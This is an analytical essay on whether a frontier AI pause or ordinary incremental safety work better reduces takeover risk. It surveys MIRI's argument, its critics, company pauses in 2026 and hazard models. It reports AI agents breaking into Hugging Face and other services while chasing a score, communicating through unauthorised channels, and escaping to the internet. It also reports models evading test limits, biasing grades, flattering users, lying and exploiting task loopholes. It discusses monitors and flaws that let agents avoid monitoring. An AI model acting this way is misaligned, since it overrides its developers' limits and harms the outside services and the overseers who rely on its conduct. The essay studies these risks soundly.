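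The case against the National Project is the clearest example of an argument that many things must all go right. The team lists seven things the United States would have to do: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any hardware or software limits, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its advantage in AI into a decisive one, and avoid a power grab at home. The team doesn't estimate their probabilities, but if each had an 80% chance given success in the earlier ones, the chance of achieving all seven would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%.

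"Unacceptable" is a much weaker verdict than "almost certain to fail". The ratings are the team's own judgments, and the team refers readers elsewhere for the full argument that AI would escape control. The team also says it is unclear exactly how hard alignment is, which is difficult to reconcile with near-certainty. The table is also limited as a guide to action because it rates a halt that countries have managed to establish, and "difficult to implement" appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. In terms of the break-even formula, the team compares *h* with *m* and leaves out *q*, the chance that the pause holds.

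### Would the goals really be wrong?

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so Yudkowsky gives it a lot of weight. Kraus points out how little it resembles AI development. No engineer watched over evolution, paused it to check its progress, tried clever test cases, or made changes. Evolution also didn't have to produce something customers would buy and regulators would allow.

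Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers this objection in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that engineers have tools that evolution lacked, and says that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the differences at length. In his view, evolution merely illustrates that the link between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind pursues is complicated and depends on accidents. He then argues, without relying on evolution, that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that together yield good performance in training. He says present AI systems show signs of this, and that developers' fixes tend to cover up a problem without reaching its cause. His example is a model that developers have painstakingly kept from misbehaving, but that misbehaves when users switch to Portuguese.

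That version is stronger because researchers can test it on real systems. The single case of evolution shows that goals can diverge, but not how often they will when someone is trying to prevent it.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* first objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. A later note to the review describes an Anthropic experiment that suggests this may be starting to happen. Models graded transcripts after learning that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and about 74% of their judgments were positive. The share fell to 3% when a positive grade would bring the punishment. This looks like a consistent preference that affects how a model does its job, as MIRI would predict. But the book predicts alien motives, and wanting to spare someone from punishment is a recognisably human one.

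Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, develops that point in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk. Today's most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Growing them may therefore make their motives less alien than designing them by hand would have. Some chatbots have flattered vulnerable users into dependence, but this has an ordinary explanation, since flattery keeps people using the product. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. If he would expect doom with either method, the fact that companies now grow AI adds little to his case.

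She also thinks present methods work better than the book suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a 2023 Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up Roose's marriage. By September 2025, though, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare. The Argument's reviewer similarly observes that chatbots answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time, so training can make some behaviour reliable.

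Bensinger replies that a chatbot can behave well enough to keep its users without being aligned in the way a superintelligence would have to be. As AI systems become more capable, they find options nobody anticipated, and their goals have to lead to acceptable choices among those options too. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds that developers haven't solved even the easier problems. Users can still word requests so that a model breaks its own rules, and models still lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is a more serious example of such failures.

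It is reasonable to give these failures more weight than the successes, because a method that fails on weak systems will probably fail on strong ones, while one that works on weak systems may not keep working. Collier agrees that techniques from 2023 might not scale. Still, if chatbots had become more hostile as they became more capable, MIRI would surely have cited that as support, so the opposite result ought to lower its confidence at least a little.

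### Does gradual progress give more than one try?

Collier argues that near-certain doom depends on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, developers will have more than one chance, because each generation will be similar enough to the last for earlier lessons to apply. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from village idiot to Einstein level in almost no time, and that it has instead spent years in between. Kraus similarly sees no reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones capable of killing everyone.

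MIRI's researchers deny that their argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Harms points out that the fictional AI Sable stays near human level until after humanity has lost control. Collier thought Yudkowsky believed that present research is irrelevant to superintelligence, but Harms thinks Yudkowsky would call it insufficient. People would learn something from a weaker system that tried to take over and failed, but they would not gain experience with one that could succeed.

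Bensinger uses the analogy of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough to seize power, and the general's loyalty before that day is poor evidence of what he will do after it. This is a good reply to the view that gradual progress removes the critical try. It applies especially well to a system that deliberately waits, because a small increase in capability could then cause a large change in behaviour.

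But gradual progress can improve the odds on that try. A disloyal general may misjudge his strength and move too soon, alerting the ruler while he can still respond. Similarly, an AI system whose goals are slightly wrong, but which isn't biding its time, would probably show faults that its developers could study as it became more capable. The point at which a coup would succeed also depends on the strength of the palace guard, not just the army. Better defences against AI would likewise delay that point, giving developers more generations of AI to learn from. None of this guarantees success, but it makes it harder to maintain that the critical try would almost certainly fail.

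Bensinger grants that slower progress would help, but only as much as having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. This comparison assumes that alignment researchers are as lost as alchemists were, which is the point in dispute. He also doubts that progress will stay gradual. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who perhaps did more than any other researcher to popularise the idea of a gradual takeoff, put the chance of an abrupt one at 30%. In 2022 he said that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he then lost the bet.

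### Would competition leave any time for care?

The premise about competition has held up better than most. Its opponents mainly argue that society will react before it is too late. Kraus finds it implausible that Sable's developers would do no real safety testing, that governments would still have no meaningful rules, and that nobody would suspect an AI of having started the plague. He expects job losses, scams and perhaps terrorism to alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own. Bensinger points to the conduct of AI companies, which he says make promises and drop them as soon as they become inconvenient.

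If public alarm led governments to stop or sharply slow frontier development, however, that would count as a frontier pause rather than muddling through. Only milder measures, such as better testing and security, can raise *m*.

The philosopher Will MacAskill favours trying every measure that helps a bit, including ways to slow AI's progress once it starts automating its own research. He puts the risk of AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and elsewhere gives his own range as 1–10%. One commenter objected that such easy wins together fall far short of the decades of delay that MIRI thinks necessary. MacAskill asks in return how anyone can be so confident that all present work, including work done with AI's help and in extra time gained by other means, will be insufficient.

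### Chains of requirements

Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough conditions for it. If doom requires four things to happen, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, its probability is 24%. If survival is the outcome with four such requirements, survival has a 24% chance and doom 76%. One has to decide which outcome is the default before multiplying the probabilities, and most of the disagreement between the two sides is about that choice.

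Critics of MIRI tend to divide the path to catastrophe into steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a path in which a hazardous AI process spreads, intervention fails, recovery fails, and the result is permanent catastrophe. They argue that each transition needs its own argument, since evidence for one does not establish the rest. They give no probability of extinction and warn that blocking one path leaves others to examine. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single scenario can therefore understate the risk, and ruling out a single route to survival can overstate it.

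The steps may not be independent. A system that can deceive its developers is also more likely to be able to steal its weights and evade monitors, so completing one step raises the odds of completing the next. This strengthens MIRI's case, provided the system is trying to complete them all.

Bensinger argues that the optimists' case also depends on a chain of assumptions: progress has to stay gradual, testing has to remain informative and researchers have to use the time well. He thinks it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that all three will hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book isn't arguing for a 10% risk, and that he wasn't disputing one. Both seem right. Bensinger's argument is a good reason to reject complacency about a double-digit risk, but it doesn't show that failure is almost certain.

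Many reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* take its warning seriously without being certain it is right. The Argument's reviewer was unsure both before and after reading it whether anyone could shape an AI's wants safely, but still finds it outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence. Collier reports that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend the book to general readers, though they are much less certain of its main claim. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That failed forecast is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be safe.

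Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Bensinger that weaker claims are the main ones relevant to decisions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares chose to emphasise a much stronger claim that they fail to justify. Bensinger largely accepted the first point. He wrote that agreement that the situation is crazy and that the world might need to halt matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is "more like 20-50%" or something worse.

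## Why do others expect muddling through to succeed?

Some people think muddling through could succeed because alignment may turn out to be easier than MIRI expects, or because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to stay in control of it. Others hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work themselves. Most people who hold these views don't claim that anyone has solved alignment. The views depend on different assumptions, and the events of 2026 bear on each differently.

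### Luck and partial measures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the most modest case. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he imagines a world with very little "dignity", Yudkowsky's word for how seriously humanity tries to survive AI. In that world, the field working on existential risk from AI stops growing in size and influence and produces no surprising insights. He thinks humanity would still have a "nontrivial" chance (more than 10%) of avoiding AI takeover.

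Karnofsky's estimate contradicts the claim that failure is almost certain, but someone could accept the estimate and still put *m* at 15%. It also covers only takeover, and he says there are further risks. But it assumes the world makes hardly any extra effort, and he thinks every bit of effort improves the odds.

He divides the task in two. Developers first have to build safe AI systems of roughly human ability. Then people have to prevent anyone else from deploying dangerous systems, and keep AI aligned as it surpasses human ability.

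The first part could be easy or "fiendishly hard". Much depends on whether training rewards what developers want or what fools them, and on whether supervisors approve each step of a task or only its result. It also matters whether a system learns to follow its supervisor's instructions as they are ordinarily meant, and whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals. In 2023 Karnofsky thought the shortest path to powerful AI looked fairly favourable. The best models at the time were trained almost entirely to predict human text, which gives them human concepts. They had very little reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for good results, so they had few opportunities to be rewarded for deceiving anyone.

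He guessed that this would get worse, and it has. Reinforcement learning is now a major part of frontier training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a higher score. His argument now has to rely more on the countermeasures he suggests. One is to train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. Another is to penalise signs of dishonesty inside a model. He admits that this might just teach models to disguise their internal states, but hopes that this will be too hard for systems of about human ability.

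In the second part, safe systems might greatly outnumber unsafe ones and help contain them. They could find a cheap alignment method that works at any level of capability, or patch security holes well enough to contain even very capable AI. They could also demonstrate the danger and so persuade governments to impose strict monitoring. In a companion piece, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Karnofsky describes how the United States might then enforce standards abroad, or block AI development there, using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. That would be a frontier pause, so this route to survival adds nothing to *m*.

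Karnofsky takes three objections seriously, though he considers each less than 50% likely to be right. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Ambitious, misaligned goals might emerge even at human-level ability. Attackers might have such an advantage that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. If each objection independently has a 40% chance of being right, the chance of success is 0.6³, or about 22%, if any one of them would cause failure, and about 65% if it would take at least two. His judgments about the individual objections are therefore compatible with very different values of *m*.

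He also argues that takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who call it nearly certain need to give a strong argument. A commenter on *Success without dignity* replied that inventors have rarely shown much foresight about the long-term effects of their inventions, and gave social media as an example. The commenter thought this justified at least moderate pessimism, but agreed that arguments about alignment and the speed of takeoff should count for much more than any starting assumption.

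Karnofsky's historical examples vary in how well they apply to AI. He says that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and cites the eradication of smallpox and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. Flawed efforts can succeed, just as a bed net with holes in it can still prevent malaria. But health workers in the smallpox campaign could return to a village they had missed, whereas MIRI argues that there is only one critical try with AI. The nuclear record is a closer comparison because one failure could have been irreversible, but it is only one case.

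Karnofsky offers a playbook as an alternative to a plan. In his usage, people need a plan when failure is the default and several specific things must go right. A playbook is a collection of measures that each help somewhat even if people neglect the others. His playbook consists of alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. A voluntary safety standard full of loopholes might still be useful if several leading companies adopted it, holdouts then had trouble recruiting, and governments later copied it into law. Security that only made stealing a model take months could protect a careful company's lead for long enough to matter. Karnofsky discloses a conflict of interest, since his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

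Amodei is more confident and claims that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He calls his strategy a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism and grants, in thezvi, that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Anthropic would be able to build superintelligence safely. He adds that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages its rivals to race too.

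### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this view. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Even when invention is sudden, adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine.

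Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence turns into power as easily as MIRI assumes. An organisation normally trusts a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and a system with the wrong goals would have to pass all those trials first. Alignment is only one protection among several, because organisations can also limit a system's permissions, monitor what it does, and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to AI's failures. They oppose trying to keep the technology in a few hands, partly because that would concentrate power.

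If they are right, *m* is high and a frontier pause would add little, since institutions would already have decades to adapt. But this assumes that AI systems gain dangerous powers no faster than people grant them. The July attack casts doubt on that assumption, because OpenAI was testing the agents and nobody had given them access to the companies they broke into. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories does not protect against a system that its developer has not yet released.

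The gap between what companies have built and what the public uses may also be growing. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios that some unreleased models surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research, and are harder to control in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect capability to advance faster than adoption, but these models may be most dangerous before anyone outside the company adopts them.

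The view also depends on the usual bottlenecks continuing to limit AI research. The evidence on this is more favourable so far. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. But he also thinks AI could help discover better training methods as early as 2027, and that models might then improve faster than people's ability to understand and supervise them.

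### Letting AI systems do the alignment work

On a third view, people only need to align systems about as capable as themselves, not a superintelligence, because large numbers of copies could then work on aligning the next generation. Karnofsky thinks this could suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers can divide much of it into many separate analyses. In *Playbook* he adds that automation will help most with lines of research that people have already developed. OpenAI similarly expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models.

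There is some early evidence that AI can help. Anthropic's automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. That is impressive, but the sample is small, and a method that worked on only 74% of such failures would still mitigate all ten about one time in twenty. The bigger limitation is that somebody had to identify the failures first, so the test couldn't include any that nobody had noticed. MIRI worries most about a system that conceals what is wrong with it.

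For automated alignment to work, the AI systems must do the research in good faith, or people must be able to catch them when they don't. People must also be able to tell good results from bad ones. MIRI doubts that either condition will be met. It is also unclear how much of the automated labour would go to safety research, because the same systems can speed up capabilities research. If automation made both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment research would be no further along when dangerous systems arrived.

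Karnofsky argues that one decisive result could be enough, so alignment research doesn't have to keep up forever. Suppose, for illustration, that such a result takes 5,000 researcher-years and that a company can run 20,000 automated researchers as good as human ones. They would finish in three months if they all worked on alignment, but would need two and a half years if only a tenth of them did. Karnofsky thinks that only months might separate human-level AI from far more capable systems, so how many researchers the company assigns to alignment could decide the outcome.

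Errors might also accumulate if each generation of AI aligns the next. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. A later generation may improve these odds by finding and repairing an earlier mistake, but it is unlikely to report the mistake if the mistake has given it a reason to conceal it.

Someone who relies mainly on automated alignment needs a separate reason to expect that the owners of the aligned systems won't use them to seize power.

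### How well did companies catch their failures?

Some failures are easy to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that made it excessively flattering. Some of its testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests looked good. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days. People noticed the error quickly and it was simple to reverse, which is roughly how Lindblom thought muddling through should work.

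The attack of July 2026 was much more serious. The agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Exame reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Anthropic's models also reached real outside systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to one company.

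OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the attack, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors examine each model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, similar to Karnofsky's watchdogs. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

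OpenAI also began isolating risky work from the internet more strictly. A month later, on 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it was still introducing the new controls. After the incident, it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October.

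Anthropic paused for a different reason. In November it delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security before going ahead, according to a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

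| Pause | Reason the company gave | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming Astra model could be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, 11 days, ended 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models |
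| Anthropic, at least six weeks, November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation | Pretraining of its next model |

OpenAI also held back a product. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse in safety tests, and later said it had wanted more time to meet its own safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, as Exame notes. The company caught a problem before release and gave up perhaps two months of sales. This still counts as muddling through because OpenAI only delayed a release.

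Outsiders can confirm some of these corrections but not others. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI has also reviewed its models' earlier activity since July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, but if it had to look back through its records to find such incidents, it probably missed many of them at the time.

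Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its writer still believes something was delayed, because the delay also appeared in Anthropic's stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company meanwhile released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. UA.News reports more concrete effects, with dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees to follow. It adds that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time.

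### Does catching today's failures predict catching the worst one?

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that companies will keep correcting AI's failures all the way to superintelligence or that they will fail at the critical try. If correction will work to the end, the chance of seeing a record like that of 2026 might be 90%. But MIRI also expects developers to catch many failures in weaker systems, so on its view the chance might be 80%. By Bayes' rule, the 2026 record should raise this person's confidence in muddling through only from 50% to 53%.

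The same record is much stronger evidence against another reason for expecting muddling through to fail, which is that companies will ignore warnings and carry on. If that were true, the chance of seeing so many pauses and disclosures might be only 30%, and the record would move an even prior to 75% in favour of muddling through. All these probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values. The companies have shown that they will react to failures they can see, but no incident so far has tested whether they could survive a failure that removes the chance to react.

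*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of short-term signals in general. It gives the example of the "Whiz Kids", who managed America's war in Vietnam using casualty statistics and kill ratios. America lost the war even though those numbers improved. AI companies could similarly fix one visible fault after another without getting closer to aligning a superintelligence. That seems a little too pessimistic about engineering. OpenAI now says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A company that can do this will have a better chance against the next runaway system than one that can't, but only if someone or something notices in time that the system needs to be stopped.

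There are already signs that more capable models fail in new ways. OpenAI describes a newer model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways around the limits. OpenAI noticed and dealt with the problem, which supports the optimists. But what OpenAI had learned from the earlier models did not hold for this one, as MIRI would expect, and this happened at a level of capability where OpenAI could recover from the mistake.

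The pauses are even more open to interpretation. An optimist can read them as evidence that ordinary development can stop when it needs to. No law forced OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and both made real sacrifices. Anthropic acted without any incident to prompt it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its August measures to reporters as part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

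An advocate of a frontier pause can reply that these companies have repeatedly found their own work too dangerous to continue, and that each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI needed to stop again about a month after announcing its first pause. Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree to a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. He evidently doesn't think it is enough for each company to decide on its own when to pause.

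Both readings fit the evidence because every fault in 2026 took only days or weeks to fix, at least to the company's own satisfaction. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a problem took a year to fix, a company that stopped for it could lose its entire lead, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic had loosened its formal commitment to pause. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its present delay if its security isn't good enough by January, so there may soon be some evidence of how long a company will wait.

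## What would the extra time buy?

A frontier pause can raise the chance of a good outcome only if people use it to do work that lowers the risk and that they would not otherwise have finished in time.

The most obvious use for the extra time is alignment research. Researchers could look for training methods that instil goals more reliably, or learn to identify a model's goals from its internal activity. Testers could spend longer on each model before a stronger one replaced it. Companies could also secure their systems. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to stop a foreign state from stealing their models, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as they did. Governments could train assessors and find out which rules work.

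Much of this safety work can go on without a pause. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September to strengthen its defences, it could probably have done the same work while training continued. But stopping meant it wasn't running those models behind faulty defences in the meantime. A pause delays more dangerous systems, so more of the safety work is complete when they arrive.

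### Danger per month and danger per advance

A pause also carries risk, because existing systems are not harmless. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) divides the danger into two parts, using a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard accrues with each month spent in a given situation, such as running a system of a given capability, because each month brings new opportunities for the system to escape or for somebody to steal it. Step hazard accrues with each advance in capability, however fast developers make it, because each advance involves training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

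State hazard is a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Step hazard is counted per advance, so the amount that falls in any one month depends on how fast developers are advancing. Hazards of both kinds have the convenient property that they add up. If the cumulative hazard over some period is *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is

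*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

Suppose a company plans three advances over 18 months. Each advance carries a step hazard of 0.10, and running whatever model the company has at the time carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month. The cumulative hazard is 3 × 0.10 + 18 × 0.01 = 0.48, which gives a 38% chance of catastrophe. Now suppose the company takes 36 months to make the same three advances, and nobody does anything useful with the extra time. The step hazard is still 0.30, but the state hazard doubles to 0.36. The total rises to 0.66, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 48%.

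Suppose the company stops for a year before its first advance and then proceeds at the original speed. The wait adds 0.12 to the total. To offset that, safety work during the pause has to remove at least a quarter of the 0.48 that lies ahead. If it removes half, the total falls to 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how the real danger divides between the two kinds. People who think existing systems are nearly harmless will see little harm in waiting, while those who think today's models could already do great damage if stolen have more reason to want the time used well.

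### Two sets of judgments

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five scenarios that differ in how much political will there is to prevent AI takeover. In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands the rest of that work to AI systems it has had to align in a hurry. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. Plan E involves almost no effort, and the priority is to create some political will. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

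These figures are his judgments, and the 68-point difference between them reflects more than ten extra years. Governments that could agree to Plan A would probably also fund more research, enforce better security and listen to warnings. Isolating the effect of time would mean imagining Plan A's ten years under the indifferent leaders of Plan E, who might achieve very little with them. The shorter plans also combine extra time with better leadership. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which works from Plan C, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders are willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on improving Plans C and D, even though Plan A has the lowest risk.

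The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how Plan A might go, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this scenario rather than predict it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan fundamentally an arms control deal, which would let both countries take the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe.

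In August 2026, the AI Futures Project also illustrated what the United States might gain by acting alone. It supposed that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group thought that chance might fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. It gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

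Some of that reduction would come less from the extra time than from changes in how companies behave. A company that had to stay under a risk limit would have a reason to use a less efficient but safer kind of AI, or one that reasons only in ways people can read. If it caught a model trying to align the next model to itself, it would have a reason to withdraw the model, which the forecasters consider more useful than just slowing down. One weakness they see in their proposal is that a monthly limit rewards a company for keeping risk low this month, and might not do enough to encourage alignment research whose benefits come much later.

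### Gan's model of safety research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out what such judgments imply. To convert a probability into a cumulative hazard, one turns the earlier formula round:

*H* = −ln(1 − *p*).

A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−*S*), so each additional 0.69 of knowledge halves that hazard. The knowledge lasts, so research on today's AI model also reduces the hazard from every later one.

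Halving the cumulative hazard means taking the square root of the chance of survival, so the same research success lowers estimated risk by very different amounts depending on the starting estimate. A person who puts the risk at 10% would lower it to about 5%, a person at 75% would lower it to 50%, and a person at 99% would lower it only to 90%. The gain in percentage points is largest at a starting risk of 75%, the figure in the AI Futures Project's example. For someone nearly certain of doom, the hazard must be halved many times before survival becomes likely, which helps explain why such people ask for decades and see little use in a year.

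The model covers the takeoff period, which again lasts 18 months at full speed. A company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The danger rises steeply with capability, and three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's 40%, treating the group's risk limits as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share. To cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research during the pause has to remove about 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, 36% of the original hazard of 1.386 (a 75% risk) is left, or 0.49. Running the first model for that year adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51, or a 40% risk. Because the 40%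 is an input to the model, getting it back as a result doesn't confirm it.

Gan then asks what it would take to meet two conditions. The combined hazard from three leading companies must never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% per company, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise overtake them. With no safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. This is 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

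If the company put all its compute into safety research, it would be using 20 times the usual amount of safety compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge would grow only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and the whole task about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the fitted figure, 30 months is too short, and no policy can keep both promises.

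Even this is too generous, because the company also needs some compute to build the stronger models. In Gan's solution, the company first does nothing but safety research for a year. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It spends the rest on safety research, and customers get nothing for the full 30 months. This policy keeps both promises as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

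The table compares different ways of using the same year, at the model's fitted productivity. The second row comes from a companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which uses the same technology.

| What the company does | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Develops at full speed | None | 75% |
| Moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on | None | 51% |
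| Pauses for a year at the start, with safety research at its usual share | 12 months | 40% (an input) |
| Pauses for a year at the start and moves capability researchers' compute to safety | 12 months | 15% |
| Does only safety research for a year, then puts all spare compute into it | 12 months | 2% |

The last three rows involve the same delay, but the risk ranges from 40% to 2%. At least in the model, what the company does with the year matters as much as having it. This weakens the case for the simplest pause on the AI Futures Project's list, in which companies must spend all their compute on customers. Such a pause is easy to enforce, but Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual speed during it, compared with about twice the usual speed if the freed compute went to safety research.

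The second row involves no pause. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and every new capability still arrives on schedule. A government could require this under muddling through, so it would raise *m* as well as *h*. An advocate of a pause should therefore compare it with muddling through plus a serious safety budget, not only with full speed. Gan finds that if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same reallocation lowers it to 14%.

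All these results depend on the productivity of safety research, and there is still no evidence of what share of the chance of catastrophe a given amount of research removes. Anthropic's automated researchers mitigated all ten of their target failures, for instance, but we can't tell from that how much they reduced that chance. The delay needed changes a lot if the guess about productivity is wrong. In a version of the model where the company slows down just enough to stay under the risk limit, it needs a year of delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half of it, and 52 months at a quarter.

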